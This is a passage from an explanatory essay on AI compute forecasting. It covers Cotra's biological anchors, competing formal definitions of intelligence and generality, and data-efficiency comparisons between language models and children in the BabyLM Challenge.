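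- Much of selection went into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also had to invent the chemistry that powers a cell, and a computer runs on electricity.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- People can notice when a population is stuck and change the search, or set a series of gradually harder tests.
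- A good test of a creature's competence may need far less computation than simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would save 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computation, or 10, or 25. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, which animals evolving in the real world did not require. If the simulation had to be physically accurate in every detail, the computation would be infeasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid that problem, but they would have to operate at normal speed, so important stages of evolution could take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That seems right, though nobody has shown how simple such an environment could be.

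### Cotra's two anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used this kind of estimate to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. An anchor is a quantity from biology used as a first guess at how much computation training such a system would take.

For her evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all animals at once. She estimated the second number from nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10²¹ are alive at any moment, each doing the equivalent of perhaps 10,000 FLOPS. That makes 10²⁵ FLOPS. (Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ is a number of neurons, so the match is a coincidence.) With roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, the total is

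10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This estimate is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The agreement is mild evidence that the arithmetic is right, but both estimates rely on very rough animal counts and on guesses about how many FLOP a neuron's activity is equivalent to.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to check Cotra's figure using energy. They converted the sunlight reaching the Earth into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gave upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰. These bounds are hard to reproduce. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so 600 million years of sunlight would allow about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their bounds must therefore count only a tiny share of the sunlight, and the result depends on how large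 that share is. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft, and it gives little reason to lower Cotra's figure.

Her lifetime anchor is far smaller. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOPS for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought machines would need more, and put the middle of her estimate a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. Existing models needed much more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful priors about faces, objects and language. She then moved the middle to 10²⁸ by giving less weight to the lowest values, because companies could already afford training runs of that size and none had produced a transformative model.

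Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a probability of only about 5% and the evolution anchor about 10%. She put 65% on estimates for a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, with middle values from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on how long it takes to get feedback on a model's performance. The evolution anchor was mainly useful as an upper bound, since she thought there was a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

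### The training runs of 2026

In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there points out that the largest ones may have used more.

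The size of data centres limits how large an undisclosed run could be. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted runs per month and expected the number to more than double by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so forty such runs a month would take about 10²⁷ FLOP. A company that used the whole site to train one model for three months could reach perhaps 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

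| | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | at most 10²⁶ |
| Largest known training run (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Lifetime anchor after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution again, corrected (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The largest known training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in 500 lifetimes. By Cotra's figures, the brains of all animals together perform that much in 50 seconds.

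The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than that run. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would close the gap in about 20 years. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions of AI computing capacity grow only about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate it would take 36 years. Neither trend could continue for that long without enormous gains in efficiency. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs at most about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take roughly 600 million years of the world's current electricity generation.

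AI developers did not have to re-run evolution to get models that can write software and contribute to mathematics. Their models can do both after about 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP may well be correct, but it is so high that it is little use for forecasting dates.

Most of those 10⁴¹ operations went into the everyday behavior of worms and insects and were not part of any search for intelligence. The model also learned from human writing. Nobody has trained a system to this level without it, so nobody knows how much computation that would take. The comparison therefore does not show that gradient descent is 200 trillion times as efficient as natural selection.

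The lifetime anchor looks much closer, but Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so the comparison must also account for more efficient training since then. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander uses an estimate that training has become about three times as efficient every year. Over six years that is a gain of about 700 times, so the largest known run is equivalent to nearly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the adjusted lifetime anchor and below all three of Cotra's middle estimates for neural networks. Cotra associated transformative AI with the world economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%, and nothing like that has happened. It might still happen with today's models, since companies take time to change how they work, but for now her doubts about the lifetime anchor look justified.

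Cotra's overall forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which Alexander considers about twenty years too late. The main problem was her growth rates, which come from the computer industry, rather than the biology. She had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, partly because of a study of image recognition, and said that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The actual improvement was nearer 200%. Computing also grew faster than she had expected, so effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. With the new rates, a later model built on Cotra's gives a date of about 2030. If one keeps her original rates and removes all the anchors except a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, the forecast barely changes.

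### Would evolution succeed a second time?

All these estimates treat the Earth as a typical planet. Even if intelligence arose on only one in every 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it arose on nearly every planet. This is called an observation selection effect, and it occurs because nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence never evolved. So the fact that humans evolved cannot, by itself, show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

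In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins and noticed that nothing there had sonar. Finding it on Earth is therefore some evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. Nobody could have noticed a lack of intelligence in the same way.

The effect could greatly raise the evolution anchor's estimate. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a programmer who re-runs evolution should expect to need about a million attempts, which raises the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

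Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which there are many observers. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers as in the hard case, so your existence strongly favours the easy case almost regardless of what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the fact that you do too doesn't favour either case, and one has to look at more detailed evidence.

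Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides some of those details. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors parted from humans' about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one captive crow bent a wire into a hook to get at food. Elephants also developed considerable intelligence separately. Observers needed only their own ancestors to become intelligent, so the selection effect can't explain intelligence in these other lineages. Evolving a crow's nervous system from a worm's therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

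Luck may still have mattered both early and late in the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Later in evolution, only one species reached human-level intelligence. That might be because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it drives out its rivals. And a crow's way of solving problems may not scale up, just as a faster computer doesn't enable a chess program to do science.

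Timing gives a further clue. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have another 1.1 billion habitable years, so among planets like it where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears this early is

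(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

This probability is about 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20, and less than one in a billion for 100, so there were probably not many hard steps. Hard steps also tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, which makes it very unlikely that two of them occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. But the calculation can't show how hard any single step was. A step that would normally take a trillion years looks the same as one that would take ten billion, because observers exist only on planets where every step happened unusually early.

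The remaining luck may not matter much to engineers, since they don't need to evolve cells or neurons. Today's models are also more direct evidence of what computers can do than anything in the fossil record. But they can't show how hard it is to find intelligence from scratch, because they learned from people, and evolution may have needed astronomical luck to produce people.

### Five hundred million years in a protein

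Machine learning has also competed with evolution at making proteins. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale introduced ESM3, a language model for proteins, and described one of its results as equivalent to simulating 500 million years of evolution. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM3 learned by filling in hidden parts of them, much as other language models learn from text. Its training data covered 2.78 billion natural proteins.

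The researchers used ESM3 to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish and corals glow. These proteins are unusual because they build their own light-emitting part from three of their amino acids. The researchers gave ESM3 the few amino acids essential to that reaction, along with the shape of a short stretch of a known protein, and had it generate the rest of a chain of 229 amino acids. They made 88 of the designs in the laboratory. One that was very different from known fluorescent proteins glowed, but was about 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to develop its colour. Starting from that design, ESM3 generated another batch, and one of these, named esmGFP, was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins.

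The protein most similar to esmGFP has the same amino acid at 58% of positions and differs at 96. To express this difference in years, the researchers looked at natural fluorescent proteins from corals and related animals. Biologists have estimated when those species separated, and species that separated longer ago tend to have proteins that differ more. A difference as large as esmGFP's corresponds to more than 500 million years of evolution.

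The figure therefore measures how different the protein is, not how long evolution would need to make one like it. Those 96 differences over 500 million years average about one every five million years, which is very slow even for evolution. In corals, a working fluorescent protein gains no advantage by becoming unlike its relatives, and many of the changes that do accumulate probably spread by chance, as Kimura's neutral theory would suggest. A breeder who selected for proteins that glow but differ as much as possible from familiar ones might make them diverge far more quickly.

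The design is still impressive. If a random change to a fluorescent protein has an even chance of leaving it working, 96 random changes would all be harmless about once in 10²⁹ attempts. ESM3 needed two small batches, so it must have learned a great deal about which amino acids can go together. But evolution produced the first fluorescent protein without any examples, whereas ESM3 learned from proteins that had already survived natural selection, including fluorescent ones. The researchers also supplied the part that makes the light.

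## Speed of learning and generality as two different measures

ESM3 learned a great deal about proteins, but it can't play chess or write a letter. Comparing it with a person requires deciding how much each skill counts, and whether to measure what the two can already do or how quickly they could learn something new. Researchers have made these choices differently in their formal definitions of intelligence, so a system can score well on one and badly on another.

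### Performance in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter surveyed dozens of definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula is

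Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
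- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three environments exist: a guessing game with a 5-bit program, a maze with an 8-bit program, and chess with a 20-bit program. A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. An agent that earns half the reward in the game and the maze, and nothing at chess, scores ½ × (1/32 + 1/256), or about 0.018, which is about 18,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the simple agent can learn some patterns in almost any environment.

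Simple environments get the most weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents.

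Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The length of that program also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test was not straightforward.

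The formula scores performance, but it also depends on learning speed because the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards an agent for alternating between two actions, with ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. An agent that repeats the same action for ten rounds before it catches on can get no more than a thousandth of the total reward. Speed here is measured in rounds, not in hours or computation. Legg and Hutter left computation out on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

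### Skill for a given amount of information

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, worried instead that developers can produce skill by supplying enough data. With unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar past situation can master any video game. In 2019, OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

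François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, the score is the average over a set of tasks of

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the learner performs the task, and value is how much the evaluators care about it. Priors, experience and difficulty are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part the learner has before training. Experience is the relevant information in the training that the learner has not yet absorbed. Difficulty is the part the learner still has to work out for itself, so it is zero if the test only repeats the training examples.

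Suppose that a solution takes 1,000 bits. Two learners both start with 100 of them, and the training examples supply another 300, which leaves 600 to work out. The first learner absorbs the examples at once. The second takes in nothing until the third showing, so the same 300 bits count three times. If both reach full skill on a task with a value of 1, their scores are

0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5
0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6

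This is close to sample efficiency. If the second learner went through its examples a hundred times as quickly, it would finish long before the first, but its score would still be 0.6. Chollet treats time, computation, energy and risk as separate kinds of efficiency that the formula could include. Systems that look equally skilled can differ enormously in these. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC, a set of grid puzzles Chollet designed to go with this definition, systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in performance relative to cost.

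The score has no meaning until someone chooses the tasks and their values, and Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective. The choice also creates a risk for any test based on the definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring talent for those puzzles.

### Speed of adaptation

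*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research should give up the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The four researchers, who include Yann LeCun, propose replacing it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

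They consider this definition closest to Chollet's but object to his use of the word "general" and to his view that AI should be compared with people. In their introduction, they count both the range of tasks a system can learn and the time it takes to learn them as part of adaptability, but their metric includes only speed.

| | What the score measures | Which tasks count | What counts as fast |
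|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward earned | All computable environments, mostly simple ones | Few rounds |
| Chollet | Skill for the information used | A chosen set | Little information |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of learning | Whatever people can do, plus other tasks with "utility" | Little time |

### Two learners

Suppose that learner A needs 10 hours to learn any task. Learner B needs 40 hours for its first task but only 6 for each later one, because some of what it learned the first time carries over. After n tasks, they have spent

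A: 10n hours
B: 40 + 6(n − 1) hours

After eight tasks, A has spent 80 hours and B has spent 82. After nine, A has spent 90 and B has spent 88, and B's lead keeps growing from there. So which one is the faster learner depends on how many skills someone needs.

The ranking also depends on how closely the tasks are related. If the later tasks have less in common with the first, so that B needs 9 hours for each instead of 6, B doesn't take the lead until the 32nd task. The tasks might also come in families, with B needing 40 hours again for the first task in each family. A needs 200 hours for 20 tasks however they are grouped, while B needs 188 hours if they form two families of ten and 290 if they form five families of four.

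B's advantage comes entirely from transfer, the gain on one task from having learned another, and some tests can't detect it. Chollet assumes for simplicity that a learner begins every task from the same blank state, though he notes that the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime. On that assumption, B would need 40 hours for every task and would always lose. If a researcher instead tested B after its first task, whatever it had learned there would count as a prior and lower its score.

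Even on a single task, the ranking of two learners can depend on when the measurement stops. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that earns 0.2 per round while it explores for 80 rounds, and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds, the first has earned about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up after 640 rounds and stays ahead from then on.

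Today's language models are more like B, because pretraining is slow but later tasks need far less training. A model can also become more general while remaining weak at learning on the job. In 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on Gemini, said the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but they still lack the ability to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

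### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues think people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player of all time. Carlsen shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet a programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. So they argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun made the same point on a podcast and said the reason is that people can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

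Losing to a computer shows a limit on how well people can play chess, which is different from a limit on how many things they can learn. A good chess player can also learn to cook, drive and keep accounts, but the program that beats them can learn none of these. Legg and Hutter point out that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

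Chollet has better evidence that human abilities are specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods a computer could use. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. These failures make sense for animals that evolved to find their way around on the ground. Chollet still calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, because people can do so much that evolution never prepared them for, such as algebra and playing the piano. He compares it to physical fitness, since human bodies evolved on the savannah and can climb Everest but can't survive on Venus.

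Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists outperform generalists. An animal that can live in many habitats rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress because its developers concentrated on that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would do worse at each task than a specialist with the same resources.

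That is plausible, but the resources are seldom the same. A company can afford to spend far more on a model with thousands of uses than on a model with one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once improves performance when the tasks share some structure, though it can do harm when they compete for the model's capacity. They point out that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they see as an admission that specialisation works. They may be right, but the user still has one system that does many things. AlphaEvolve fits their argument only partly, since it concentrates on one problem at a time but has worked on both mathematics and Google's data centres.

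Goldfeder and colleagues' strongest claim is that full generality is impossible. They reason that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. That follows only if the shares are equal. A system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, and every task would get some. Legg and Hutter's weights work similarly. They add up to no more than 1, so a finite, though possibly huge, number of environments accounts for almost the whole score. A learner also doesn't have to divide its energy in advance. It can wait to see which tasks come up and learn those, which is the ability Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure.

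### General or universal?

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A universally intelligent system, in Legg and Hutter's sense, would act intelligently in every computable environment. For Hassabis, a general system only needs an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models to be approximations of Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

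Hassabis conceded that any real, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In the chess example, Carlsen has limited memory and time for each move, but Hassabis found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, arguing that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, it has finite memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

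They are right that the limits matter. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop would also meet Hassabis's condition, by trying one program after another until one fitted the data. Legg and Hutter similarly observed in 2007 that solving a problem in the very long run may not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions can be enough. Hassabis's condition therefore doesn't explain what is special about people.

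The "tiny sliver", however, is no more informative. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ different rules that say yes or no to each setting. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so nobody can learn them except by memorising the answers. Every possible learner can master only a tiny fraction of them from a few examples, so this is not a limitation specific to people. A more useful measure of generality would be the number of interesting tasks a learner can pick up within a reasonable time. Hassabis's invention example is relevant here, because people care about science and aircraft design, and evolution did not train them for either.

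### What No Free Lunch rules out

The patternless rules also explain what is wrong with another argument for specialisation, which relies on the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose a task has eight possible cases, each with the answer yes or no. A learner sees the answers to six of them and has to guess the other two. If all possible sets of answers are equally likely, the last two are equally likely to be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, whatever the first six were. Any guess is right half the time on average, so no learner can do better than chance.

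David Wolpert proved this in general form in 1996. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from the theorems that AGI is not feasible if it is defined to cover everything computable. But the theorems average over all possible problems with equal weight, which describes a world where the past is no guide to the future. If real tasks were like that, nobody could adapt to them quickly either, and SAI would be as impossible as AGI.

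Legg and Hutter had already replied to this objection in 2007. Their formula doesn't give every environment the same weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They thought another theorem might limit how high a computable agent can score, but they knew of none. Chollet likewise pointed out that the tasks that matter in this universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested how much real tasks differ from one another. The chance that a computer could shorten a random string by 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, but real data sets compress a great deal because they contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged the numbers into squares, and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks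 learned to predict the answers better than chance, even though the numbers had no spatial layout. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, was much more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones. Even untrained language models with random weights had this bias.

A preference for simplicity therefore seems to suit a wide range of tasks, but it isn't always enough. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees the label "false" at −0.75 on a line and "true" at 0.15. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true" and negative numbers are "false", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

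Goldblum and colleagues also question the idea that a human expert has to choose a specialised method for each problem. A program can try many methods on examples it has set aside and keep the best one. The danger is that one of them does well by luck, but a standard formula shows how small that danger is. With 95% confidence, the chosen method's true error rate exceeds its measured one by no more than

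√((ln M + ln 20) / 2n)

where M is the number of methods and n is the number of examples. For 1,000 methods and 10,000 examples, this is 2.2 percentage points. For a million methods it is 2.9. So one system can contain a huge number of specialists and still choose well among them, if it has enough examples to test them on and enough computing power to run them.

None of this proves that a single learner can match the best specialist at everything. The picture networks beat chance on tables of flight delays, which is much easier than beating a program built for such tables. Goldfeder and colleagues are also right that every learner needs some assumptions about the problems it will meet. But the theorem does not show how many tasks one set of assumptions can serve, and the number seems to be large for tasks that people care about.

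### Choosing the tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues claim that one advantage of SAI is that researchers can measure it. They dismiss OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But a researcher measuring speed of learning also has to choose which tasks the system should learn, and the result depends on how varied those tasks are. Learner B is ahead when the twenty tasks come from two families, but learner A is ahead when they come from five.

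The definition of SAI covers any task that people can do, plus tasks outside the human domain that have "utility", which makes it broader than most of the definitions of AGI that the paper rejects. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions, and they consider the choice largely separate from their argument. The choice may not affect their case against the word "general", but it does affect the metric. Someone who counts only economic value would test a system on different tasks from someone who also counts care for elderly relatives, and the two could rank the same systems in opposite orders.

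A speed test also needs a fixed standard of success. Suppose one program learns to play decent chess in two hours and never improves, while another takes 20 hours to reach the same level but eventually becomes a master. The first is ten times as fast at reaching decent play, but it would fail a test that required mastery. For a fair comparison, Chollet says that systems must be able to learn the same tasks and must aim for the same level of skill, and that they should start with similar priors. Goldfeder and colleagues could adopt these conditions and still emphasize speed, but they would then have to publish a list of tasks, much as the people who test for AGI do.

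### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no list of tasks would yield a single correct ranking. They reject the common picture in which AI climbs from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting point. But they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the vast number of possible goals and environments.

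Suppose an AI system scores 90 for mathematics and 20 for handling objects, while a person scores 50 and 80. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, the AI scores higher, by 69 to 59. If it counts for 40%, the person scores higher, by 68 to 48. Legg and Hutter's weights don't settle which ranking is right, because they depend on the choice of a programming language and on accepting Occam's razor as the right guide. Rankings by speed of learning also depend on the weights, since a system may learn mathematics quickly and physical skills slowly.

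Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with abilities far above the human level in some areas, far below it in others, and odd mistakes even in its best subjects. They conclude that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has broad abilities, because any link between such puzzles and other skills has been found only in studies of humans. They also conclude that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks broad abilities. For example, image-recognition programs can mislabel a photograph after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. Work in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that such programs respond consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see, though critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions are a similar weakness in people, and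 nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

The argument doesn't apply when one system does better than another at every task, because that system ranks higher under any weighting. It would also be weaker if skills tended to rise and fall together across AI systems, as they do to some extent across people, because a single number would then lose less information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they claim only that a single scale discards a great deal of information when the correlations between skills are weak. Researchers can measure how weak those correlations are.

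A particular purpose can also determine how much weight each task gets. An employer who wants to automate part of a job knows roughly which tasks it involves, how often each one comes up, and how much damage a mistake would do. That employer gains nothing from a system's skill at tasks outside the job, and one strange mistake may matter a great deal.

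## How much machines must see, and how far their skills transfer

Researchers have measured how much data today's models need and how far their skills carry over to new tasks. Measurements of data needs usually start with children. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses an estimate that an English-speaking child takes in about 100 million words by the age of 12. That is about 23,000 words a day, or two and a half hours of steady talk. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current large language models typically train on trillions of words. At 23,000 words a day, a child would need about 120,000 years to take in one trillion words.

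Some models need even more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. If that is about 25 trillion words, it is as many as 250,000 children hear together.

Some of the extra text that machines train on teaches them a wider range of subjects than a child learns. No 12-year-old knows tax law, organic chemistry and a dozen programming languages. A fairer comparison would train a machine on only as many words as a child gets and test what it learns.

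### What a child's ration of words can teach

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits how much text a language model can train on. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track that allows 100 million words and a smaller one that allows 10 million. Since 2025 the rules have also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. The organisers had noticed that extra passes improved the results, and no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times.

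The standard grammar test, BLiMP, pairs sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model's score is how often it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the best English score on the BabyLM leaderboard for a model trained on about 100 million words was 80.75%. On the 10-million-word track, ten leading models from September 2026 scored between 67% and 73%, according to Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*.

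A child who hears 23,000 words a day has heard ten million by about 14 months, when most children say only a few words. So the machine isn't obviously the slower learner on this narrow skill.

Ten million words were enough to teach the ten models a fair amount of grammar but almost nothing about what happens to objects. One test describes objects being moved around and asks where they end up. If someone takes a key out of a drawer and puts it in a box, the model should say that the key is in the box. The models scored between 17% and 29%. The 2025 version of the test offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored 20%. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the models scored between 36% and 41%, while guessing gets 37.5%.

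The highest overall score was 42.25, for a model by Yang and colleagues. The score averages nine very different measures, including how well a model's predictions explain human reading times, so it doesn't mean the model has learned 42% of English. The best entry from any other team scored 41.80.

Qiushi Engine, an AI system, developed the winning model on its own, from reading the literature to running the experiments. Among other things, it restated some passages more compactly, which freed part of the word budget. It also hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. In 2025, too, the most effective entries changed the network's design or what it had to predict, although many teams tried a curriculum, such as easy texts before hard ones. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes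 one winner that adjusted which words it hid as training went on.

Help from a larger model has not closed the gap either. A new track in 2025 let a larger model correct the small one's writing or give it feedback, but Charpentier and colleagues report that scores were generally higher in the ordinary track, where models trained on text without that help.

### Whether pretraining is childhood or evolution

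All these comparisons start from a network with random weights, whereas a child is born with a prior from evolution. In interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2025, three researchers disagreed about how much this matters.

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks language models begin with the wrong kind of learning. Animals try things and learn from what happens, and a squirrel is never given a list of correct actions to imitate. On this view, pretraining on text has no close counterpart in nature, and researchers should first understand how a squirrel learns.

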